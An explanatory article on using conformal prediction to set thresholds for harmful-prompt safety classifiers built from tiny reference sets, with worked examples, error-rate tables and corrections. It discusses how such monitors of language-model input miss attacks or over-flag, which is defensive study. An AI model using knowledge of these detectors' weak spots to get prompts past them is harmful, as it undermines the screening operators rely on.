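# Can conformal methods give reliable error rates for safety classifiers built on tiny reference sets?

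## What does a conformal threshold promise for a harmful-prompt detector?

A harmful-prompt detector, or safety classifier, screens the prompts that people send to a language model. It gives more suspicious prompts higher scores and flags every prompt that scores above a threshold. The operator may then block a flagged prompt or pass it to a human reviewer. The threshold determines how many harmless prompts the detector flags and how many harmful ones it misses.

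Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for choosing the threshold. The operator collects prompts with known labels, scores them, and uses the ranking of the scores to set the threshold. The resulting bound on an error rate holds for any number of examples and any distribution of scores. Such a bound is attractive for a recent class of detectors whose builders work from tens of labelled prompts, sometimes fewer, and so have little data for measuring an error rate directly.

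### Detectors built from a few examples

Ronchetti (2026) reports in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* that most detectors in production are separate language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on labelled safety data. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard, an early example, on about 10,000 prompts and responses, according to *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024). Changing the safety policy then requires new data and another round of training.

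Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, skip the training. Their detector stores 50 benign and 50 harmful prompts and compares each new prompt with them, using the internal activity of an ordinary language model. Ronchetti sets out the computation. At each of nine evenly spaced layers, the detector takes the model's hidden state (the vector of numbers that the layer produces) at the last token of the prompt. It rescales that vector by the mean and spread of the stored prompts, then finds the 13 stored prompts nearest to it by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Those 13 neighbours vote, each with a weight of one over its distance:

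layer score = (total weight of the harmful neighbours) / (total weight of all 13 neighbours)

If nine of 13 equally distant neighbours are harmful, the layer score is 9/13, or 0.69. The detector averages the scores across layers, giving more weight to the layers that separate the two classes best, to get a score between 0 and 1. A small sentence encoder produces a second score by the same kind of vote. The detector uses whichever score is clearly farther from 0.5, or a blend if they are about equally far. Changing the policy takes under ten seconds because only the stored prompts change.

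GradSafe, a detector by Xie and colleagues, needs only four reference prompts, two benign and two harmful. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss, which describes how changing each parameter would make that reply more or less likely. On certain parameters, the gradients of harmful prompts point in similar directions, while those of benign prompts do not. GradSafe divides Llama-2's weight matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns, keeps those that most clearly separate the harmful reference prompts from the benign ones, and stores the average gradient of the two harmful prompts for each. A new prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the stored gradient, averaged over these rows and columns.

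With so few references, the detector's performance depends on which ones the builder picks. Xie and colleagues drew two harmful reference prompts at random from a pool of ten, and repeated the draw ten times. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five harmful references, the average rose to 0.928 and the standard deviation fell to 0.022.

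Other detectors summarise the labelled examples as prototypes, which are average positions in the space of hidden states or embeddings. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, compute one benign and one harmful mean at every layer. They measure a prompt's distance to each mean with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where prompts vary a lot, and they learn a weight for each layer. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, first fine-tune a sentence encoder to separate the two classes. They then cluster each class and score a prompt by its distance to the nearest harmful and the nearest benign cluster centre. Prototypes need more labelled data than kNNGuard. Chrabąszcz and colleagues match fine-tuned detectors with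 as few as 1,000 labelled samples, and Qiu and Li build their prototypes from between 624 and 7,919, which is six to eighty times what kNNGuard stores.

### Two sets of examples, two error rates

All these examples form the reference set, which determines the score. Setting a threshold requires separate data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) write the score as s(x; R), where x is the prompt and R the reference set, and use a second set C, the calibration set, to fix the threshold. One detector they test, MTK, compares a prompt with 800 benign and 800 harmful stored prompts, and they use a further 200 benign prompts to set its threshold. Replacing C changes only the threshold, but replacing R changes the scores themselves, so the operator has to calibrate again. An operator who wants a stated error rate from kNNGuard therefore needs more labelled prompts than its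 "50 benign and 50 harmful".

Many detectors have no such second set. Xie and colleagues set GradSafe's threshold by hand at 0.25 for both of their benchmarks, and an operator could not have worked out the detector's error rates from that number. At that threshold, GradSafe missed 5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, a suite of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts that tests for excessive caution. The precision they report implies that it also flagged 32 of the 250 harmless prompts, or 12.8%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, it missed a third of the harmful ones.

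A detector's false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful prompts it fails to flag. The operator sets a target for each, α for the false-positive rate and β for the miss rate. Many papers report recall, or true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives.

The target false-positive rate should be lower than one might expect, because almost all traffic is benign. Suppose 0.1% of one million prompts are harmful, so that 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are benign. A detector that misses 20% of the harmful prompts catches 800.

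| False-positive rate | Benign prompts flagged | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 89% |

A better detector would barely change the first two rows. Even one that caught all 1,000 harmful prompts would, at a false-positive rate of 1%, raise ten false alarms for every real one. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A 1% false-positive rate sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts daily. If the true rate is 1.5%, they receive about 750, and a test set with equal numbers of both classes would hardly reveal the difference. IBM put a detector of implicit hate speech into an internal prompting tool with over 25,000 users, and users soon found that it labelled innocuous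 text as harmful (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*). Tehabsim and colleagues report results at a 5% false-positive rate mainly for comparison with earlier work and treat 1% as closer to deployment. By the arithmetic above, even 1% is high for a service with a large volume of ordinary traffic.

### Choosing the threshold by rank

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and several colleagues developed conformal prediction from the 1990s on. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) credit the method's basic theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005).

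Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version. It is called "split" because it keeps the calibration examples separate from the data used to build the model. For a detector, it works as follows.

1. Freeze the score. The operator settles the reference set, the layers and every other setting, and changes nothing afterwards.
2. Collect n benign prompts that played no part in the first step, and score them.
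3. For each new prompt x with score s(x), count the calibration prompts that score at least as high, and compute p(x) = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
4. Flag x if p(x) ≤ α.

The number p(x) is the conformal p-value. A small value means that few known benign prompts looked as suspicious as the prompt being tested. Bista and colleagues, who apply the same formula to phishing emails, warn against reading the p-value as the probability that a message is malicious or legitimate. In the table, more than nine in ten flagged prompts are benign at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a small p-value doesn't mean that a prompt is probably harmful.

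Suppose an operator has 19 benign calibration prompts, the two highest scoring 0.62 and 0.55, and wants a false-positive rate of at most 5%. A new prompt that scores 0.70 outscores all 19, so its p-value is 1/20, or 5%, and the detector flags it. A prompt at 0.60 falls below one calibration prompt, so its p-value is 2/20, or 10%, and it passes. A prompt at exactly 0.62 also passes, because the formula counts ties against flagging. The detector therefore flags a prompt only if it outscores all 19. This target requires at least 19 calibration prompts, because with 18 the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, about 5.3%, and the detector would never flag anything.

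A new benign prompt can trigger a false positive only if it scores higher than all of the original 19. If it comes from the same source as they do, it is no more likely than any of the others to have the top score among the 20, so the probability of this is 1/20, or 5%.

For the general proof, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new benign prompt. Let Rⱼ be the number of these n + 1 scores that are at least as high as Sⱼ, counting Sⱼ itself. The p-value of the new prompt is Rₙ₊₁/(n + 1). Let k be α(n + 1), rounded down. The detector flags the new prompt exactly when Rₙ₊₁ ≤ k.

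At most k of the n + 1 scores can have Rⱼ ≤ k. If more than k did, the lowest of them would have more than k scores at or above it, counting itself, so its own Rⱼ would exceed k, a contradiction. The expected number of scores with Rⱼ ≤ k is therefore at most k. This expected number is the sum of the n + 1 scores' probabilities of having Rⱼ ≤ k, which are all equal. So the probability for the new prompt's score is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

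The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration prompts and the new prompt doesn't change their joint probability. This assumption justifies the step from "at most k of the scores" to "the same probability for each". The proof works regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. Independent draws from one stable stream of traffic are exchangeable.

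The assumption can fail even before the traffic changes. This happens if the developer skips the freezing step and calibrates on the reference prompts themselves. A stored benign prompt in kNNGuard lies at distance zero from itself, so it would look safer than a fresh one, and the threshold would come out too low. The assumption can also fail because of how "known benign" prompts are collected. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed legitimate messages are usually ones that the system cleared automatically, that an analyst reviewed or that a customer vouched for, and none of these groups is a random sample. Messages that an earlier filter cleared are likely to be easy to classify, so a threshold set on them would flag more than the intended share of ordinary traffic.

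The "+ 1" in the formula matters most when the calibration set is small. An operator with 20 benign prompts who wants a 5% rate might set the threshold at the second-highest score, so that one calibration prompt in 20 is above it. A new benign prompt exceeds that score if it ranks first or second among all 21 prompts, which happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the target. The conformal rule uses the highest score instead, which gives 1/21, or 4.8%. With 200 prompts, the two rules give 5.5% and 5.0%, so the correction hardly matters.

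Without ties, exactly k scores meet the condition, and the false-positive rate equals k/(n + 1), which falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties push the rate lower, and they are common in this field. A vote among 13 neighbours returns exactly zero whenever all 13 are benign, and when Bista and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it gave only 11 different values across the corpus. Ties never break the bound, but they can make the threshold stricter than the operator intended, so that the detector catches fewer harmful prompts.

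The probability in the theorem is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new prompt. Angelopoulos and Bates call this marginal coverage. An operator, however, draws one calibration set and keeps using the threshold it produces. When that set has only 19 prompts, the threshold's false-positive rate may be well above or below 5%.

### What the bound leaves out

The conformal procedure uses no harmful prompts, so it cannot bound the miss rate. That requires a set of known attacks and a separate argument. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that the conformal guarantee holds even when the score is random noise. With a 5% false-positive target, a detector using such a score would flag 5% of benign prompts and 5% of harmful ones, so it would miss 95% of attacks while still meeting the target.

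Conformal calibration only provides a defensible threshold. It doesn't help a weak detector rank prompts better, because the p-value can only fall as the score rises, so calibration never reverses the order of two prompts. Ranking is commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. On short prompts from a content-safety benchmark, Ronchetti measured an AUROC for kNNGuard of 0.810 with the model Qwen3.5-4B and 0.746 with Gemma-4-E4B-it. At 0.746, about a quarter of the pairs of harmful and benign prompts are in the wrong order, both before and after calibration.

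The bound also applies to benign traffic as a whole, not to each group of users or topics. Suppose 90% of benign prompts are in English and the detector flags 2% of them, while it flags 32% of the benign prompts in other languages. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, which meets the 5% target despite the much higher rate for other languages. The false-positive rate may also vary with prompt length. With a reference set of short prompts, kNNGuard's layer-based score on Qwen3.5-4B reached an AUROC of 0.777 on short inputs, but only 0.587 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. Ronchetti attributes part of the drop to a drift in hidden states as prompts get longer, and such drift can also shift the scores of long benign prompts. An operator can get a bound for each group by calibrating each one separately, but at a 5% target every group then needs at least 19 benign calibration prompts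 of its own, or 190 in total for ten topics.

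## How much is the promise worth with only tens of calibration prompts?

The conformal bound holds on average over calibration sets, so the error rate an operator gets from a single set can be well above or below the target. With 19 benign prompts and a 5% target, for example, the threshold might flag 1% of benign traffic or 15%.

### The smallest possible p-value

No p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of benign calibration prompts, so a 5% target needs at least 19 prompts, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999. With fewer prompts, the detector flags nothing, so the guarantee still holds because the false-positive rate is zero, but the detector misses every attack.

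Above the minimum, the average false-positive rate is k/(n + 1), where k is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number. At a 5% target, k is 1 for 19 to 38 prompts, so the average rate falls from 5% to 1/39, or 2.6%, over that range. The 39th prompt raises k to 2 and brings the rate back to 5%. An operator who doubles the calibration set from 19 to 38 prompts therefore gets, on average, a stricter detector that catches fewer attacks.

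### How far one threshold can stray from the average

Let F be the false-positive rate of the deployed threshold, meaning the share of all future benign prompts that score above it. The distribution of F over random calibration sets has an exact form if the scores have no ties and the calibration prompts are drawn independently from the traffic the detector will screen.

For each calibration prompt i, let Uᵢ be the share of benign traffic that scores higher than it does. The prompt is a random draw from that traffic, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, and Uᵢ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the kth-highest calibration score, so F is the kth-smallest of the n values U₁, …, Uₙ. It exceeds a rate x exactly when fewer than k of these values are at or below x. Each value has probability x of being that low, independently of the others, which gives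 a binomial sum:

P(F > x) = Σ C(n, j) · xʲ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. A variable with these probabilities follows the beta distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its variance is k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) points out that the usual conformal guarantee constrains only the mean.

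With 19 prompts and k = 1, the sum has a single term, (1 − x)¹⁹. The chance that the deployed rate exceeds 10%, twice the target, is therefore 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. This happens when none of the 19 prompts comes from the most suspicious-looking tenth of benign traffic, so their highest score is too low. Half of all calibration sets give a rate below 3.6%, and one in 20 gives a rate above 14.6%. A service with 999,000 benign prompts would get about 50,000 false alarms on average, but more than 145,000 if its calibration set were among the worst one in 20.

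The same formula gives the figures for larger calibration sets, all with a 5% target:

| Calibration prompts (n) | k | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5.0% | 4.8 points | 37.7% | 13.5% |
| 59 | 3 | 5.0% | 2.8 points | 42.9% | 5.7% |
| 99 | 5 | 5.0% | 2.2 points | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 1.5 points | 45.5% | 0.4% |
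| 299 | 15 | 5.0% | 1.3 points | 46.8% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 48.0% | below 0.01% |

As the number of calibration prompts grows, the chance that the error rate exceeds 5% rises towards one half, because the distribution of the rate becomes more symmetrical around its mean. But any excess tends to be smaller. With 1,000 prompts, a rate of 5.7% would not be unusual, while 10% would be practically impossible.

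A 1% target needs about five times as many prompts for the same relative precision. With 99 prompts, k is again 1, and the chance that the deployed rate is more than double the target is 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. The standard deviation of the deployed rate is about one percentage point, as large as the target.

Error rates vary in the same way on real data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calibrated a spam filter on 999 emails, spam and legitimate together, with a target error rate of 5% for each class. Over eight random splits of the data, the filter rejected between 3.7% and 6.9% of the legitimate emails in the test set, averaging 5.1%. Some of that range is noise from test sets of only 1,000 emails.

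These bounds still hold when scores are tied. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the beta distribution gives a lower bound on coverage with ties, so the chance of an excessive false-positive rate is at most the figure in the table. Dependence between calibration prompts is more serious. Nineteen prompts from three users who each write in their own style contain less information than 19 prompts from 19 users, so the deployed rate can vary more than the table indicates.

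### A guarantee for the threshold in use

Vovk studied a stronger kind of promise, the calibration-conditional guarantee. The operator chooses a tolerance δ as well as the target α, and requires that

P(F > α) ≤ δ

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With α and δ both at 5%, at least 19 out of 20 operators who followed the procedure would deploy a threshold whose own false-positive rate is at most 5%. Under the marginal guarantee, nearly half of them could exceed 5%.

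The most cautious threshold that the calibration data can supply is the highest benign score. For that threshold, k is 1 and P(F > α) is (1 − α)ⁿ. If even this probability is above δ, no calibration score will do. The minimum number of prompts is therefore

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, this gives 59 prompts for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These are about three times the minimum needed to flag anything under the marginal guarantee.

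Rearranging the formula gives the lowest false-positive rate that a set of n prompts can certify, which is 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this is 25.9% for ten prompts, 14.6% for 19, and 5.8% for 50. For more than about 20 prompts, 3/n is a good approximation. kNNGuard stores 50 benign prompts, and even a second set of that size, kept entirely for calibration, would fall just short of certifying a 5% rate.

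The exact binomial calculation matters at these sizes. Many papers use a simpler bound that follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Vovk gives both. In the simpler form, a threshold calibrated at level α has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a false-positive rate of at most

α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 59 prompts, a nominal error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the simpler bound on the true error rate is 20.9%, while the exact calculation gives 10.3%. An operator using the simpler bound would need about 600 prompts to certify a 5% rate and about 15,000 to certify 1%. Someone who sees these figures in a paper might wrongly conclude that a few hundred prompts are useless.

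*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) stresses that a calibration-conditional guarantee still averages over inputs. The false-positive rate for one language or topic can therefore be far above 5%. But if the overall rate is 5%, groups in which the detector flags at least half of the benign prompts can make up at most a tenth of benign traffic.

### One correction under several names

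Statisticians have derived the same method for choosing the threshold in different ways. Vovk traces his version to the classical theory of tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Another version comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises one kind of error while keeping the other under a strict limit. A detector's operator likewise wants to miss as few attacks as possible while keeping false positives under a strict limit.

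Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed that common ways of choosing a threshold often exceed the target false-positive rate. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each. In the terms used here, benign scores followed a normal distribution centred on 0 and harmful scores one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the benign points exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

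Their remedy is the "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any classifier that produces a score:

1. Split the benign examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the score on one half, together with the harmful examples.
3. Score the n examples in the other half and treat each score as a candidate threshold.
4. For each candidate, compute the probability that its true false-positive rate exceeds α. This is the binomial sum above with x = α.
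5. Use the lowest candidate for which this probability is at most δ.

When Tong and colleagues applied it to the same simulated data with α and δ at 5%, at least 95% of the thresholds met the target. They also give the minimum of 59 examples for that setting. (Two further minimums in their paper, 45 and 29, have changed places: a 5% target at 90% confidence needs 45, and a 10% target at 95% confidence needs 29.)

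Tong and colleagues applied their method to predicting state-led mass killings, using a data set in which only 60 of 6,365 observations were followed by the start of one. They wanted to limit missed killings, and splitting the data left 30 of the 60 cases for setting the threshold. With their best classifier, they suggested that a ceiling of 20% on missed killings, at 90% confidence, might be reasonable for users who could accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. With 30 cases, they could have guaranteed a ceiling as low as 7.4% at the same confidence, but only by using the most cautious threshold, which would have produced more false alarms.

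*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) presents the Small-Sample Beta Correction, which starts from conformal prediction. The user requests an error rate α and a tolerance δ. For each possible k, the algorithm uses the beta distribution to compute the probability of meeting the request. It returns the largest k for which this probability is at least 1 − δ, or "infeasible" if there is none. For the same α and δ, this gives the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm, because both invert the same binomial sum. Zwart adds a variant for a limited number of future cases, such as the next 100, which also accounts for random variation that can push the observed error rate in those cases above the true one.

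Zwart tested that variant in a simulation with a million calibration draws, a target of 10% and a tolerance of 10%. The table shows how often the error rate over the next 100 cases exceeded 10%. The third method uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart (DKWM) inequality, which bounds the error of the whole estimated distribution at once, so it is stricter than a single threshold requires.

| Calibration examples | Ordinary conformal rule | Small-Sample Beta Correction | DKWM correction |
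|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 40.8% | 9.6% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 41.3% | 9.7% | below 0.01% |
| 500 | 41.5% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

The correction stays just under the permitted 10% at most sizes. At 50 examples it falls further below the limit, because k must be a whole number and k = 3 would exceed the limit, which leaves k = 2. The simulated data meet the theory's assumptions exactly, so the results confirm the arithmetic and the code but can't show how well the method works on real traffic.

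Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) reached the same correction in engineering, in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They work with surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations, such as those of air pressure on an aircraft. An engineer may need a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft, and some regions have few data points. The engineer chooses a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, and the procedure solves for the rank at which the beta distribution meets both, then rounds it in the cautious direction. The same calculation can also find the coverage that an engineer can claim for an existing predictor, or the number of examples to collect.

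In 10,000 repetitions of a simulation with a nominal coverage of 90%, about 46% of the ordinary conformal predictors calibrated on 100 examples covered less than 90% of cases, and about 10% covered less than 86%. With 1,000 examples, coverage stayed close to 90%. The corrected predictors covered at least 90% of cases with the requested confidence of 95%, but their prediction intervals were wider. As the calibration set grows, the corrected and ordinary methods converge.

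### What the correction costs in missed attacks

For a detector, the equivalent of a wider interval is a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. How many more depends on how well the score separates the two classes. In the simulated population of Tong and colleagues, for example, a threshold with a false-positive rate of exactly 5% catches 64% of the harmful points. The next table shows what happens if the operator instead demands 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%.

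| Calibration prompts | Ordinary threshold (rank from the top) | Corrected threshold (rank from the top) | Average false-positive rate after correction | Harmful points caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1st | none available | – | – |
| 59 | 3rd | 1st | 1.7% | 45% |
| 99 | 5th | 2nd | 2.0% | 48% |
| 200 | 10th | 5th | 2.5% | 52% |
| 299 | 15th | 9th | 3.0% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50th | 39th | 3.9% | 59% |

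Certification becomes possible at 59 prompts, but 59 is a poor target because the operator uses on average only a third of the permitted false positives and loses 19 percentage points of detection. Most of that loss remains at 200 prompts.

The ordinary rule avoids this systematic loss, but its detection rate, like its false-positive rate, depends on which prompts happen to be in the calibration set. Two operators with the same detector, traffic and target could therefore see very different results. With 19 prompts, the middle 80% of calibration sets give false-positive rates between 0.6% and 11.4%. In the same simulated population, the corresponding thresholds catch between 29% and 79% of the harmful points.

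Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest relaxing either the minimum coverage or the confidence when the corrected predictor is too cautious to be useful. With 59 prompts, an operator who accepts 80% confidence instead of 95% can use the second-highest score as the threshold. The average false-positive rate then rises to 3.3%, and the detector catches 57% of the harmful points. That may be sensible where a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but it is harder to defend where the detector blocks paying users automatically.

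Zwart measured how much less decisive the corrections make predictions on Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemicals, where some classes have few examples. The predictor could name one label, both or neither, and naming both leaves the question open. Over twelve tests and 100 random splits, the ordinary rule named 1.41 labels on average, the Small-Sample Beta Correction 1.54 and the DKWM correction 1.78. The Small-Sample Beta Correction, which uses an exact calculation, therefore added about a third as many labels as the DKWM correction, which uses a general inequality.

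### Does conformal prediction work for any n?

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but only on average over possible calibration sets, so it tells an operator very little about a single small one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects to the way medical researchers cite the guarantee, because an unlucky draw of a small calibration set may still lead to poor coverage. Vovk wrote in 2012 that with a small data set, one has to be content with the unconditional (average) guarantee or give up formal guarantees altogether.

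The corrected methods can be misread in a similar way. The *Theory and Deployment Guide* for the Small-Sample Beta Correction (SSBC) software advertises "exact guarantees for ANY n" and lists 20 as an example of n. With a 10% target and a 10% tolerance, the method needs at least 22 examples, so a user with 20 would get the answer "infeasible". The guide's worked example also sets the corrected level too high. For 50 examples, a 10% target and 95% confidence, it gives about 5.7%, whereas the formula in Zwart's paper gives 2/51, or 3.9%.

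The average false-alarm rate is the right quantity for some users. Suppose a company runs detectors for 1,000 customers and calibrates each one on 19 of that customer's own prompts. If the customers send similar amounts of traffic, the company's detectors will flag close to 5% of all benign prompts, and it can plan its review staff around that figure. However, about 135 of the customers will have a detector that flags more than 10% of their benign prompts. The average is also useful to an operator who recalibrates every week on fresh prompts, since good and bad weeks offset each other over a year. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold has no later calibrations to offset a bad one.

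That operator also can't tell from the calibration scores whether the draw was lucky, because the rule fixes in advance how many calibration prompts lie above the threshold. To check, Zwart recommends a separate audit set of fresh benign prompts, which the operator scores only after fixing the threshold. If the detector flags none of 59 such prompts, the operator can state with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 5%, by the same arithmetic as before. But even a detector with a true rate of 1% would fail this audit about 45% of the time by flagging at least one prompt. With a larger audit set, the operator could support the same claim despite a few false alarms. Bista and colleagues, whose target was 1%, recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples for calibration alone.

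## Can the same few examples both build the detector and calibrate it?

Using the same benign prompts to build the score and set the threshold can push the false-positive rate close to 100% if nothing corrects for the reuse. An operator with 40 benign prompts may still want to use all 40 for both, because otherwise every prompt in the calibration set is one fewer for the reference set.

### Why a detector looks too good on its own examples

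Consider a simple detector that stores 19 benign prompts and scores a new prompt by its distance to the nearest of them. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same if each prompt is a point on a line:

1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 11, 14, 15, 16, 19, 21, 22, 26, 28, 29, 32, 33, 40

If the operator scores the stored prompts with the finished detector, each prompt is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. All 19 calibration scores are then zero, so the threshold is zero and the detector flags every new prompt that doesn't coincide with a stored one.

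kNNGuard's distance-weighted vote has the same problem. Suppose the software replaces a distance of zero with 0.001, and a stored benign prompt has six benign and six harmful neighbours, all at distance 0.2. Its own vote weighs 1/0.001, or 1,000, and the six harmful votes together weigh 30, so its score is 30/1,060, or 0.03. A new benign prompt with seven benign and six harmful neighbours at that distance scores 6/13, or 0.46.

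*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that the general cause is overfitting. A model's errors are usually smaller on its training points than on new ones. The paper studies intervals that should contain an unknown number with a stated probability, and constructs cases in which intervals calibrated on the training points never contain it.

Splitting the data restores the guarantee, but with small samples it leaves fewer examples for fitting the detector and makes the p-values coarser, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes. An even split of 40 prompts gives the detector 20 examples of ordinary traffic for comparison and leaves 20 for calibration. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, whereas calibrating on all 40 would allow 1/41.

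### Adding the new prompt to the reference set

Full conformal prediction avoids the split by treating the new prompt exactly like the stored ones:

1. Add the new prompt to the n benign references for the moment.
2. Score each of the n + 1 prompts against the other n.
3. Compute the share of these n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the new prompt's own. This is its p-value.
4. Flag the prompt if the p-value is at most α, then remove it from the references.

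If the new prompt is benign and exchangeable with the others, the n + 1 scores are also exchangeable, because the same calculation produces each of them. The proof for split conformal prediction then applies unchanged, and the false-positive rate is at most α.

In the example, the stored prompt at 40 is 7 away from its nearest neighbour, the prompts at 8, 19 and 26 are 2 away from theirs, and the other 15 are 1 away. A new prompt at 48 is 8 away from the nearest stored one. Adding it changes none of the stored prompts' scores, so its score is the highest of the 20 and its p-value is 1/20. The detector therefore flags it at a 5% target.

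A new prompt at 45 has a score of 5. The prompt at 40 is closer to this new prompt than to the one at 33, so its score drops from 7 to 5 and ties with the new prompt's score. The p-value is 2/20, and the new prompt passes.

The operator could have skipped the recalculation. Adding a new prompt can lower a stored prompt's score only to the distance between the two. That distance is at least the new prompt's score, which is the distance to its nearest stored prompt. A stored score that was at least as high as the new one therefore stays at least as high. The operator can compute the threshold once from the stored prompts alone, and here it is 7.

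*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) proves that this shortcut is valid and uses it in a warning system for quadcopters. A person watches recorded or simulated flights and stops any that look unsafe, and the system stores the quadcopter's state at that moment. It later raises an alarm whenever the quadcopter comes close enough to a stored state. The guarantee limits missed failures because the stored examples are unsafe, but the same theorem limits false positives when the stored examples are benign prompts.

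Feldman and colleagues tried their nearest-neighbour warning system in a simulation where the autopilot crashed in 52% of flights. They built the system from 25 unsafe flights plus some safe ones, tested it on 500 new flights, and repeated this 20 times. The share of flights that crashed without an alarm stayed within the guaranteed limit. For comparison, they fitted standard classifiers on 15 of the unsafe flights and calibrated them on the other 10. This split raises the lowest miss rate that the method can guarantee from 1/26 (3.8%) to 1/11 (9.1%). The nearest-neighbour system also separated safe from unsafe flights better than neural networks and support vector machines, and about as well as the best random forest.

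Their best score was the distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the distance to the nearest safe one, and the theorem still holds for this score. For prompts, the equivalent is the distance to the nearest benign reference minus the distance to the nearest harmful one, with only the benign references left out, one at a time.

The shortcut requires an embedding that was not fitted to the same examples. kNNGuard violates this condition because its rescaling and layer weights both come from the stored prompts. Its operator would have to recompute both with each new prompt included. This takes only arithmetic on about a hundred stored vectors, so full conformal prediction looks practical for kNNGuard. For Qiu and Li's detector, it would require fine-tuning a sentence encoder again for every new prompt.

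Full conformal prediction also gives only a marginal guarantee. With a separate calibration set, the deployed error rate follows an exact beta distribution, but Feldman and colleagues note that this result doesn't carry over directly to full conformal prediction. An operator who wants to certify a particular threshold with the binomial calculation still needs held-out prompts.

### Leaving out one prompt at a time

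The jackknife takes less computation. For each stored prompt, the operator builds a detector from the other n − 1 prompts and uses it to score the one left out. The detector built from all n prompts scores new prompts. For the nearest-neighbour distance, this is the same as the shortcut above, so the guarantee holds. There is no guarantee in general, because a detector built from n prompts can behave differently from one built from n − 1. Barber and colleagues construct a case in which the jackknife fails every time.

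Their remedy, the jackknife+, always compares two prompts using the same detector. To compare the new prompt with stored prompt i, it scores both with the detector built without i. To get the p-value, it counts the stored prompts that score at least as high as the new one, adds one, and divides the total by n + 1. The error rate is then at most 2α.

The factor of two comes from a counting argument about a tournament among n + 1 benign prompts, including the new one. In each match, a detector built from the other n − 1 prompts scores the two competing prompts, and the higher score wins. With k equal to α(n + 1) rounded down, the jackknife+ flags the new prompt if it wins all but at most k − 1 of its matches.

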